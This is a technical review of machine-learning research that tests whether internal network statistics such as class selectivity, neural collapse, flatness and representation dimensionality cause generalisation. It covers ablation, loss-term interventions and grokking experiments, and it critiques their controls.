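*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes conflicting results from ablation studies, which remove units from a trained network. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity was either unrelated to generalisation or associated with worse generalisation. Amjad and colleagues found the same when they removed one unit at a time, but when they removed many in succession, the results suggested that selectivity helped. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a selective unit lowered accuracy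 on some classes and raised it on others, which could leave overall accuracy unchanged. If several units do the same job, removing one has little effect. Ablation also can't show whether a network has to develop selective units to learn.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore put selectivity into the loss. For each unit, they computed

selectivity index = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and r is its average activation for all the others. (They also added a tiny constant to the denominator so that dead units don't cause division by zero.) A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. If m is 3 and r is 1, the index is 0.5. The index misses some information, since a unit that says a little about many classes gets a low score.

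The researchers averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, leaving out the output layer because it has to be selective. They multiplied this average by α and used the result as the extra term in the loss. For each setting, they trained 20 networks with different random seeds, using two ResNets and a network similar to VGG16, an older design. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

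| Network and images | Reduction in selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times (0.35 to 0.22) | Up from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times (0.35 to 0.12) | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | Down 0.5 points |
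| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | Down about 1 point |

Raising selectivity reduced accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the drop was significant even with the weakest reward for selectivity, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. The researchers checked two other explanations for the drop. The first was dead units, which became more common in ResNet20 as regularisation got stronger, but further analysis ruled them out as the cause. The second was that units had stopped responding to most inputs, but most units still responded to at least 80% of inputs after accuracy had clearly fallen.

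So these networks learn more selectivity than they need. It is less certain that lower selectivity itself caused the two-point gain on Tiny ImageNet, because the penalty may have helped in some other way, and there was no similar gain on CIFAR-10.

### Did the selectivity move elsewhere?

A network could satisfy the penalty without losing information by spreading its selectivity over several units. Suppose one unit responds with 1 to cats and 0 to dogs, and another does the reverse, so both have an index of 1. If the network replaces them with two mixtures, one equal to twice the first unit plus the second and the other equal to the first plus twice the second, the first mixture responds with 2 to cats and 1 to dogs, and the second with 1 and 2. Both indices drop to 1/3, but the next layer can still recover the original cat unit exactly by doubling the first mixture, subtracting the second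 and dividing by 3.

Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the penalty had only mixed the units. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares representations while ignoring invertible linear mixing. If the penalty had only mixed the units, a penalised network should have been as similar to an ordinary network as to another penalised one. It was less similar to the ordinary network at every penalty strength on CIFAR-10, and at every strength except the weakest on Tiny ImageNet. That rules out simple mixing, though the extra difference may not be in selectivity.

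In a second, more direct check, the researchers searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had removed selectivity from the layer as a whole and not only from its individual units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same at every penalty strength. Classes therefore remained easy to separate near the output, where classification depends on it.

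### Selective units early in training

A penalty applied throughout training can't show whether selectivity matters only at certain times. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers.

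The researchers then applied a strong penalty, α = −20, to the early and middle layers only. Networks penalised from the start did significantly worse throughout training, but those penalised from epoch 1 or later did almost as well as ordinary ones. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also hurt performance, so ordinary training seems to produce roughly the right amount of selectivity.

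Ranadive and colleagues suspect that selective units provide a shortcut early in training. Representations in the first and last layers were unusually similar at the start of training, as they would be if the network were still nearly linear and later layers could reuse the early layers' class signals. The researchers do not know how the shortcut helps later learning.

The strong penalty (α = −20) could have disrupted early training just by competing with the main loss. An untrained classifier that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9, and with this penalty an average selectivity of 0.3 would add 6 to that. A penalty of α = −1 from the start made little difference. When the researchers switched off the strong penalty after the first few epochs, the networks slowly recovered over more than 20 further epochs. Early selectivity may therefore speed up learning without being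 necessary for it.

### Neural collapse and relative flatness

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, applied the same kind of test to two statistics that both tend to appear late in training, when networks generalise well. They measured both at the penultimate layer, whose representations feed the classifier head. Neural collapse has four parts:

- All examples of a class have the same representation.
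- The class averages are equally far from the overall average and equally far from one another.
- The head's weights for each class point towards that class's average.
- The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest average.

The averages of three collapsed classes form an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, the directions from the overall average to any two class averages are about 96 degrees apart.

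To measure collapse with one number, Han and colleagues used a clustering score. For two classes with spreads V₁ and V₂, whose averages are a distance D apart, the contribution is

(V₁ + V₂) / (2D²),

and the score adds this up over all pairs of classes. A low score means strong collapse. If both spreads are 2 and the distance is 4, the contribution is 0.125. It falls to about 0.03 if each class shrinks to a spread of 0.5, or if the classes keep their spread and move to a distance of 8.

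Relative flatness measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the head's weights and scales it by the size of those weights, so rescaling individual units doesn't affect it. Its definition is

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ × trace(Hₛₜ),

where the sum covers all pairs s and t of rows in the weight matrix, ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is the inner product of two rows, and Hₛₜ is the matching block of the Hessian. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum.

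Computing κ is expensive in large networks, so Han and colleagues used an upper bound:

sharpness score = (size of the head's weights)² × (size of the representation)² × (1 − Σ pⱼ²).

Here pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. The last factor measures uncertainty. With ten classes, it is 0.9 if all the probabilities are equal, about 0.19 if the network gives one class 90%, and about 0.02 if it gives one class 99%. A confident network therefore gets a low sharpness score unless its weights or representations are very large.

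### Which comes first in grokking

Grokking separates memorisation from generalisation, which usually overlap in time. Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. The clustering score began to fall while the network was still memorising, but the sharpness score stayed high until accuracy on new data began to rise, and then fell steeply. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this order doesn't establish causation.

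Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, found a different order in a four-layer network trained on MNIST. The spread within classes shrank as test accuracy rose, rather than when the network fitted its training data. This held at every strength of weight decay, and stronger decay made both happen earlier. Their theory predicts the delay because the time to fit the data does not depend on weight decay, while the time for the spread within classes to shrink grows as weight decay gets weaker.

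The two papers define collapse differently, which may explain some of their disagreement. Han and colleagues' score falls when classes merely move apart, but Sakamoto and Sato's measure doesn't, because it divides the spread by the size of the largest representation. The tasks and architectures also differ.

Sakamoto and Sato also proved that tightly clustered classes limit the error. For two classes, let m be the distance from a class's average to the decision boundary, which passes through the origin, and let v be the class's variance on new data. That class's error is then at most 1/(1 + m²/v). If m is 0.3, reducing v from 0.09 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 50% to 10%. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, so a network with widely spread classes can still be accurate. The experiments don't show that collapse drives grokking, because weight decay changed both collapse and accuracy.

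### Accuracy without collapse

Han and colleagues tested whether collapse is necessary by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a reward for a high clustering score. The score dropped briefly, then rose for the rest of training, and the angles between the class averages moved away from the equally spaced arrangement. Training accuracy, validation accuracy and the sharpness score all matched those of ordinary networks. They report that networks encouraged to collapse also generalised equally well.

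This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a network must collapse to generalise, but only in a narrow setting. The reward worked at one strength. A reward ten times stronger made training unstable, and one ten times weaker had almost no effect. The networks also reached only about 78% validation accuracy, because the researchers used an architecture poorly suited to small images and no data augmentation (random cropping and flipping). With augmentation and a better-suited version of the architecture, accuracy reached 94%, but the same reward no longer raised the clustering score. The experiment therefore does not show whether the more accurate networks can generalise without collapsing.

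### Why collapse and flatness appear together

Han and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, collapse leads to flatness. In a fully collapsed network, the head's weights for each class equal some number s times the offset of that class's average from the overall average. If there are ten classes and each offset has length 1, the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by 10s/9.

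Continued training can lower the loss further by increasing s. The squared size of the weights grows in proportion to s², but the probabilities of the wrong classes shrink exponentially. For large s, relative flatness is at most about

1,000 × s² × e^(−10s/9).

This limit is about 1.5 at s = 10 and 0.00009 at s = 20. The exponential dominates, so the minimum gets flatter as s increases.

The theorem explains why the two statistics often appear together, but it depends on s growing. Han and colleagues point out that the loss can stay sharp even under perfect collapse, because the size of the head's weights does not affect the clustering score. Relative flatness, the theorem's conclusion, can also occur in networks that have never collapsed. If a head classifies all the training data correctly, doubling its weights quadruples their squared size, but with repeated doubling the uncertainty eventually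 falls much faster than the squared size grows. A network that has only memorised its training data can therefore get a very low sharpness score by becoming more confident.

### Pushing networks away from flatness

In their main experiment, Han and colleagues rewarded a high sharpness score. The networks still fit nearly all their training data, but they did worse on new data. Validation accuracy was about 60% instead of 78% on CIFAR-10, and about 38% instead of 43% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Two small language models, fine-tuned to sort sentences into five grades of sentiment, reached 37–38% instead of 44–45%.

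When the researchers removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered to about its usual level and the sharpness score fell, from 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10. But at the same time they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, began to lower it gradually, and added weight decay. The recovery therefore shows that the damage was reversible, but not that removing the reward was enough to reverse it.

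The reward also conflicts directly with the main loss, as Han and colleagues describe in their appendix. The main loss falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answer, while the sharpness score rises with uncertainty. A weak reward has no effect because the main loss soon makes the network confident, and a strong one can make the weights grow without limit. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues fixed the size of the representation at 1 and capped the size of the head's weights. Neither change affected ordinary training.

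These limits also put a ceiling on the sharpness score. On CIFAR-10, the cap was 50 and the greatest possible uncertainty for ten classes is 0.9, so the score could not exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. The same calculation works for the other tasks:

| Task | Cap on weights | Highest possible score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2,250 | 2,210 |
| ImageNet-100 | 150 | 22,275 | 22,213 |
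| Sentiment, TinyBERT | 30 | 720 | Above 700 |
| Sentiment, DistilGPT2 | 30 | 720 | Above 600 |

The networks were close to the ceiling, which requires both the largest weights allowed and nearly equal probabilities for all classes. On CIFAR-10, a typical prediction with this much uncertainty would give 22% to one class and 8.7% to each of the other nine. The researchers softened the probabilities when they computed the reward. If the reported score uses the softened values, the actual prediction would give the top class about 42%, which is still very low for an image the network has seen hundreds of times.

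A classifier that scores the right class only slightly above the others on its training images could easily misclassify new images. The drop in accuracy might come from this low confidence rather than from the curvature of the loss. Training networks with equally low confidence but small weights, and so a low sharpness score, could test this. If they lost as much accuracy, sharpness would not be the explanation.

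Some of Han and colleagues' runs are also evidence against strict necessity. With a reward one-tenth as strong, the CIFAR-10 network still had a high sharpness score, but its accuracy was only slightly below 78%. Han and colleagues conclude that a moderate reward can produce sharp minima without much loss of accuracy. Lowering the weight cap to 20 also left the score high, with accuracy at about 75%. These were single runs, but a sharp network that does almost as well as a flat one is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's title. The wording in the abstract is weaker and describes flatness as "potentially necessary".

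### A rerun with a corrected score

The sharpness score is the bound that Opazo inflated without changing a network's predictions, by adding the same vector to every class's weights so that all the class scores rise equally. In September 2026 Opazo objected that rewarding the sharpness score therefore pushes two networks with identical predictions in different directions. Opazo raised the sharpness score a hundredfold this way in five CIFAR-10 classifiers. After one training step with the reward, the altered and unaltered versions disagreed almost completely about the probability of some class for at least one image. The hundredfold increase was deliberately extreme, far larger than the inflation in ordinarily trained classifiers.

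Opazo also repeated the long CIFAR-10 experiment, and the networks trained with the reward again lost accuracy. They fell behind by an average of 10.6 percentage points (range 7.0 to 16.6), then recovered after Opazo removed the reward and made the planned changes to the optimiser.

The resemblance to grokking was weaker. A delayed rise in accuracy counts as grokking only if the network has already memorised its training data. None of the five runs both memorised the data and fell ten points behind on the test set. Three did only the first, and two did only the second. Opazo then used a corrected score, which ignores vectors shared by all the classes, and saw both signs in only one of five runs with one version and two of five with another. The results on modular addition were also inconclusive. Opazo concludes that these experiments do not settle whether flatness itself is necessary.

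### When a necessary statistic is a poor lever

Preventing flatness hurt generalisation, but Han and colleagues cite earlier attempts to train for low relative flatness that did not substantially improve generalisation. They suggest that ordinary training already favours flat minima, and that relative flatness is more useful as a diagnostic than as a training target.

A network may need flatness only up to a point, as can be true of the number of directions a layer uses. Suppose a network's accuracy is 78% whenever its sharpness score is below 100, and falls by four points each time the score doubles beyond that. Raising the score to 2,210 would reduce accuracy to about 60%. If ordinary training already ends at a score of 2, lowering it to 1 would not change accuracy. A score of 500 would then be a good reason to investigate, but a method that makes networks flatter than usual would be a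 waste of effort.

In this example, the score has a causal effect above 100 and none below it. Researchers who used a regulariser only to lower the score would therefore conclude that it doesn't matter, while those who only raised it might recommend lowering it everywhere. Class selectivity behaved differently. On Tiny ImageNet, a moderate reduction helped, but large changes in either direction hurt.

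The asymmetry could also arise because the reward for sharpness harmed generalisation in some way other than by making the networks sharp. If so, networks that become sharp for other reasons should still generalise well.

### Flat networks that never generalise

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested this in October 2026 by pushing networks towards flatness. He used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each step has three parts:

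1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights.
2. Move temporarily a distance ρ uphill, in the direction of g, and compute the gradient there.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

The temporary move reaches a higher loss in a narrow valley than in a wide one, so the method should discourage sharp minima. Each step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one because it needs two gradients.

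Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers on modular addition, using 30% of all the number pairs for training. He trained them without regularisation, with SAM, with weight decay, and with both. He used five seeds for each setting and nine values of ρ. A run counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 99% on both the training pairs and the others. The table gives his results for a one-layer model adding numbers modulo 97, with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as a second measure of sharpness:

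| Training | Successful runs | Average epoch of success | Largest eigenvalue | Han and colleagues' sharpness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | None | 0.0017 | 27 |
| SAM, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | None | 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 11,169 | 0.16 | 15 |
| Both, ρ = 1 | 5 of 5 | 2,798 | 0.73 | 741 |

By either measure, SAM alone gave the flattest networks, but they got only about a third of the unseen sums right, while the sharpest networks in the table learned to add. Across all settings, none of the 180 runs with SAM alone succeeded, compared with 99% of the 200 runs that used weight decay. Flatness is therefore not enough for generalisation on this task. The successful runs with high sharpness scores are also evidence against a fixed sharpness threshold that every network must meet to generalise.

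Confidence may explain part of this pattern. Without weight decay, a network can keep increasing its weights, which makes its predictions more certain and the loss flatter even if it has only memorised the answers. Harwani warns that the sharpness score changes with confidence and scale, and says his results therefore need not contradict those of Han and colleagues. A measure that separated curvature from confidence might still prove necessary.

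Harwani also built two small ReLU networks that fit the same training data perfectly. Every input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. One network memorises the training examples, with a separate hidden unit for each. The other has a unit for each combination of the first two numbers, so it gives the right answer for every input. The trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature over all directions, is identical for both.

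With d = 10 and the simplest scaling, the trace is 12 for both networks. But the squared weights add up to 92 for each unit of the memorising network, or 9,200 for 100 training examples, compared with 16 for the whole generalising network. Weight decay therefore favours the network that generalises, while flatness doesn't distinguish between them.

### Why sharpness-aware minimisation works

Adding SAM to weight decay made grokking up to four times faster in Harwani's experiments. His explanation is that SAM makes it harder for training to settle on a memorised solution. Near a minimum with curvature c, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηc, as in the theory of spectral collapse. SAM, in an approximation, multiplies it by

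1 − ηc(1 + γc),

where γ grows with ρ. With η = 0.1, c = 15 and γ = 0.05, the first factor is −0.5, so the error halves and changes sign at each step. The second is about −1.6, so the error grows and the network leaves the minimum. In Harwani's small model, this difference appears only once the weights are small enough, which would explain why SAM needs weight decay. The rank term that Prakash and colleagues tested on Continual ImageNet also helped only in combination with a weight penalty.

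Because each SAM step takes twice as much computation, a fourfold reduction in epochs only roughly halves the total computation. In the two-layer models the best speed-up was about twofold, so SAM would save no computation there. The speed-up also does not require a flatter final network. In the one-layer example, combining SAM with weight decay gave a largest eigenvalue of 0.73, compared with 0.16 for weight decay alone. In the two-layer models, however, SAM greatly reduced this eigenvalue.

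SAM often improves accuracy on images, but flatness may not be the reason. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* compares networks trained with and without SAM, weight decay and data augmentation, using the same initial weights and the same data order. The regularised networks often ended in sharper minima, even when measured by relative flatness, and still generalised better. Flatter minima went with smaller generalisation gaps among the networks without regularisation, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

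A simpler experiment from the same work suggests why. The researchers trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. A sharp minimum can therefore reflect a boundary that has to be precise. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) proposes something similar for modular arithmetic, where the general solution relies on precisely aligned wave patterns that small errors would destroy. A memorised table of answers doesn't need that precision and could sit in a flat region.

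Other researchers explain SAM's benefits without relying on curvature. One theory that Harwani reviews is that SAM penalises large gradients, and another is that it favours solutions with small total absolute weight in a simple kind of linear network. Some evidence does support flatness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that SAM and smaller batches each led to minima with a larger surrounding volume of low loss and to modest gains in accuracy. But the paper also argues that this benefit is fundamentally different from the benefit of more training data.

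*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can end in a minimum that is not flat, using convex problems, whose loss has a single bowl-shaped basin. A closely related method does reach flat minima, but in some cases these generalise worse than the solutions that ordinary gradient descent finds. These cases are specially constructed, so they don't show how often SAM fails in practice.

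## Interventions that change more than the statistic

Adding a term to the training loss can change a statistic, but it also changes other things. The reward for sharpness also lowered the networks' confidence. Such side effects are hard to avoid because an internal statistic summarises many weights or activations. A layer with 512 units has a covariance matrix with 131,328 distinct entries, and the participation ratio reduces them to one number. Many different changes to the layer produce the same change in the ratio, and a researcher who wants to raise the ratio has to pick one. If accuracy then falls, the cause may be the new ratio or some other effect of that change.

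An intervention can also push activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that in simple settings, swapping coordinates between representations eventually creates combinations that the network does not produce by itself. The paper also shows that three popular techniques create such combinations.

### Noise in an image classifier

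Among the 52 image classifiers that Yadav compared, those with a higher participation ratio tended to be more accurate. When the inputs were CIFAR-10 images instead of ImageNet photographs, the correlation was 0.75 after adjusting for model size. To test whether the ratio affects accuracy, Yadav trained three classifiers on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to their final representations at test time.

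| Network | Ratio without noise | Ratio with the strongest noise | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9.8 | 229 | −1.5 |
| ResNet34 | 9.2 | 226 | −1.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 10.0 | 676 | −75.7 |

Across all networks and noise levels, the change in the ratio had a correlation of −0.94 with the change in accuracy. Yadav concludes that the geometry of the representation affects accuracy.

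However, a higher ratio went with better accuracy among the 52 classifiers and with worse accuracy under noise. These results can both reflect an effect of the ratio only if that effect reverses at some point, which the experiment does not test. Even without an intervention, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy can be negative. It was −0.96 among eight language models fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of sentences.

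Noise can also harm accuracy directly, because it disturbs the classifier head's inputs. Suppose a representation has variance 3.4 along each of ten directions and none along the other 502, which the head ignores. Its participation ratio is 10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, the strongest level in the ResNet18 test, adds 0.36 to the variance along every direction. This raises the ratio to about 231, but only the noise in the original ten directions affects the head's scores. Adding noise to those ten directions alone would do the same damage and leave the ratio at 10.

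Yadav's experiment lacks a control that disturbs the representation equally but leaves the statistic unchanged. One option would be to rotate the representation without adjusting the head. Rotation preserves the participation ratio, and the angle could be chosen to move the points as far as the noise does. If accuracy fell as much in the control, the drop in the original experiment could not be attributed to the ratio.

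Yadav did try four kinds of noise, and each gave a correlation between −0.91 and −0.99. But stronger noise of any kind raises the ratio and damages the scores, so these correlations would be strong even if the ratio had no effect. It is more informative to compare different kinds of noise at similar ratios:

| Noise added to ResNet18 | Participation ratio | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
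| Uniform, up to ±0.4 | 33.8 | −0.24 |
| Dropout, 40% of units | 35.8 | −0.79 |
| Uniform, up to ±0.5 | 51.7 | −0.43 |
| Dropout, 50% of units | 51.3 | −0.86 |
| Extreme values in 10% of units | 54.0 | −0.41 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.3 | 56.1 | −0.49 |

Dropout lowered accuracy about two to three times as much as uniform noise did at nearly the same ratio. The differences are small, but larger than the 0.14-point gap between two reported results for the same Gaussian setting. The networks differed far more. At the strongest noise level, DenseNet121's ratio rose about three times as much as ResNet18's, while its accuracy fell about 50 times as much.

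Yadav also lowered the ratio by discarding the weakest directions of the representation. Keeping about 15 directions preserved 95% of the variance and left accuracy almost unchanged in all three networks. Yadav counts this as causal evidence in the other direction, but the ratio fell by only about 1, and accuracy should have risen if a lower ratio were better.

Accuracy fell abruptly when Yadav kept fewer than nine directions. In ResNet18, going from nine to eight lowered the ratio by only 0.7 but reduced accuracy by about 3 points, twice the loss from raising the ratio by 219. The other two networks also lost 2 to 3 points at this step. The averages of ten classes can differ along at most nine directions, so the ninth probably carried information that the head needed.

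### Noise that did little harm

An older experiment on batch normalisation is informative because its disruptive intervention did no damage. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to have mean 0 and variance 1 over each batch, then applies a trainable scale and shift. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in 2015 and attributed its success to a reduction in internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as training updates the earlier layers.

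Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps training by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. They trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and added noise after each batch-normalisation layer, with a mean and variance that changed at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than one with none.

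The same noise prevented a network without batch normalisation from training at all. That result alone does not show that covariate shift ruins training, because the noise also obscured the signal between layers, which could have ruined training by itself.

A null result under a disruptive intervention is more informative than a harmful one, because harm could come from the statistic or from any side effect. If the shift were harmful, the noisy network could have trained well only if some other effect of the noise cancelled the harm, and noise seldom makes training easier. The null result still depends on the noise having increased the shift, which Santurkar and colleagues checked by plotting the activations. It also applies only to networks with batch normalisation, which may tolerate shifts that would harm other networks.

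The shift can also be defined by how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers update. By this measure, batch normalisation often made the shift worse. In a 25-layer linear network, the gradients barely changed without batch normalisation. With it, the gradients before and after an update were almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation helps by making the loss smoother, so that a gradient remains reliable over a longer step. Three other ways of normalising activations also smoothed the loss and trained about as well, even though they do not keep the distributions stable. This supports their explanation, but the researchers did not vary smoothness on its own. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) agrees that reducing covariate shift does not seem to be a valid explanation.

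### Controlling for weight norm in grokking

The delay before a network generalises is a convenient outcome to measure in grokking experiments. In 2026 several researchers tried to change this delay by changing the network's representations. Such changes usually also affect the weight norm, which itself has a large effect on the delay.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes experiments that held the norm at multiples of a reference value by rescaling all the weights together. The time to grokking grew exponentially with the multiple. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) gives the exponent as about 7.5, so raising the norm by a tenth of the reference value roughly doubles the time. Different strengths of weight decay could not produce the high norms that caused the long delays, so weaker regularisation does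 not explain the delays.

Constant rescaling is itself a disturbance, however. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) reports a test that separates the rescaling from the norm. The researcher trained a network until it had memorised the data, then continued from that same state in four ways:

- with no rescaling
- with the norm held at its current value
- with the norm held 15% higher
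- with the norm divided by 1.15 and held there

The last three use the same operation and differ only in the value of the norm. Among them, a higher norm meant a longer delay in all twelve seeds. Holding the norm at its current value is the matched control that the noise experiment lacked. This control slows grokking compared with no rescaling, because the norm would otherwise have fallen. Comparing a raised norm only with ordinary training would therefore have mixed the effect of raising the norm with the effect of stopping its fall.

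### Preventing a fall in entropy

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly a representation spreads its variance by computing the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of the total variance and dividing it by its maximum. In a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97, this number fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time the network grokked. With 128 units, that is equivalent to going from about 44 equally strong directions to 19. The drop came before grokking in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps.

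To prevent the drop, they replaced each representation during training with a mixture of 90% of itself and 10% of another example's. This delayed grokking from step 14,360 on average to step 19,420. They then repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights to follow the norm of the ordinary runs. 28 of 30 runs grokked, at step 22,664 on average, so a change in norm cannot explain the delay.

Mixing gives the classifier a blend of two sums that usually have different answers, which could slow learning whatever happens to the entropy. The slower learning therefore does not show that entropy is the cause. Mixing also may not affect the entropy directly. If the other example is random, mixing multiplies every eigenvalue by about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves each one's share of the total, and so the entropy, unchanged. The entropy may have stayed high because the network was slower to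 learn the general solution.

Truong and colleagues report that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the usual threshold, yet all ten runs in the first mixing experiment still grokked, which is evidence that falling below the threshold is not necessary for grokking. It is not sufficient either, since the entropy of a simple feed-forward network fell from 0.76 to 0.15 without the network generalising in 80,000 steps.

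Truong and colleagues called this evidence "causal" in earlier versions of the paper, but they use "interventional" in the current version, including its title. They say they did not rule out that mixing also changed the gradients, the optimiser's running averages or the behaviour of attention. They think a fully causal claim would require randomised changes to the entropy with all such factors controlled. In one proposition, however, they still call entropy collapse the "primary causal driver" of generalisation.

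### Forcing the number of directions down

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, pushed the opposite way by penalizing variance outside the strongest few directions of each hidden layer, after an initial period of ordinary training. On modular addition, feed-forward networks grokked after about 7,000 steps instead of 362,000 (an average that counts one failed run as 500,000, the step limit). Transformers grokked after 33,000 steps instead of 66,000.

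The participation ratio does not explain these changes well. In ordinary feed-forward networks, the ratio in the deepest layer had halved by about step 19,000, but grokking came about 264,000 steps later. With the penalty, the gap was only 2,000 to 3,000 steps. A lower ratio also did not consistently mean faster grokking. Networks with 16 exempt directions and networks with 64 both took about 7,000 steps on average, although exempting 64 left the ratio higher. Exempting only two or four directions raised the average to between 17,000 and 18,000 steps.

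The penalty was harmful in wider transformers. At a width of 64, only two of five runs grokked with it, compared with all five without it. At a width of 128, only one run grokked with the penalty. Kazanskii suggests that the penalty needs retuning for each width.

A network could also respond to the penalty partly by shrinking its representations, which lowers the penalty without changing the participation ratio. If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1 and only the strongest direction is exempt, the penalty and the ratio are both 2. Halving every activation divides the eigenvalues by four, so the penalty falls to 0.5 but the ratio stays at 2.

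Kazanskii did not match the weight norm between conditions. The closest comparison is stronger weight decay, which reduced the average time to grokking to about 27,000 steps, though with wide variation between runs. Ordinary regularisation therefore achieved most of the reduction. Kazanskii shows that the penalty can control when a network groks, but acknowledges that this does not make dimensionality the sole cause.

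### Keeping the loss and changing its content

Howe used more extensive controls. The task was again to add two numbers a and b modulo 97. Howe added a term to the loss that pulled together the representations of examples in the same group and pushed different groups apart. The conditions with this term differed only in how the examples were grouped. Another condition omitted the term but matched the weight norm at each epoch to that of the runs with the correct groups.

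| Training condition | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 |
| Groups with the same a + b, the correct answer | 22 of 30 |
| Groups with the same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups of the same sizes | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary training with the copied norm | 0 of 15 |

The random groups used the same form of loss as the correct ones, so the difference must come from which examples the loss grouped together. Random groups are also harder to learn, but that is not the whole explanation. In a companion experiment, Howe grouped numbers into bands by size, a pattern a network can learn, and only 1 of 15 runs generalised. Howe attributes this to addition and subtraction both relying on periodic features of the inputs, while size bands need different features.

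The extra term also raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. The copied-norm runs show that such an increase can prevent generalisation, so it probably hid part of the term's benefit. When Howe kept the correct groups but held the norm at 45, all ten runs generalised, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed. Some of this gain may come from the low norm alone. The comparison can't rule this out because it includes no runs with the norm held at 45 without the extra term.

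### Checks after an intervention

Researchers should first measure whether an intervention changed the property it was meant to change. Dapaah, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) plan to do this in *Training Dynamics of Neural Software Defect Predictors under Coupled Data-Quality Issues*, a study of flawed training data. They intend to vary two flaws, class imbalance and class overlap, and to measure both after every change. If an attempt to increase the overlap fails, they will flag that dataset or exclude it from the overlap analysis.

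Measuring both flaws also shows what else the intervention changed. In grokking experiments, this means recording at least the weight norm, the training loss and the size of the representations. Matching the norm rules out only one side effect, as the mixing experiment shows.

Changing the statistic by two different methods helps because the methods are unlikely to share all their side effects. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a design that starts every run from the same weights. Two conditions aim to increase a geometric signal, one with a single push and the other with repeated noise. Two more aim to suppress it, one by removing part of the gradient and the other by penalising that part. If both suppression methods delay grokking by similar amounts for the same change in the signal, the signal is more likely to be a cause. Dapaah and colleagues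 also plan separate interventions that reduce each flaw, to test whether the patterns that appear when the flaw increases weaken when it decreases. They would treat such agreement as evidence of robustness, not causal proof, because the procedures for reducing the flaws introduce their own artefacts.

A matched control applies a similar disturbance without changing the statistic. For Kazanskii's penalty, the control could train networks without the penalty but rescale each layer's representations to their size in the penalised runs. This rescaling would not directly change the participation ratio. If those networks also grokked after 7,000 steps, the speed-up would come from smaller representations rather than fewer directions.

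## Removing units and directions from trained networks

An intervention during training affects everything the network learns afterwards. Ablation avoids this because researchers switch off one part of a trained network and leave the other weights unchanged.

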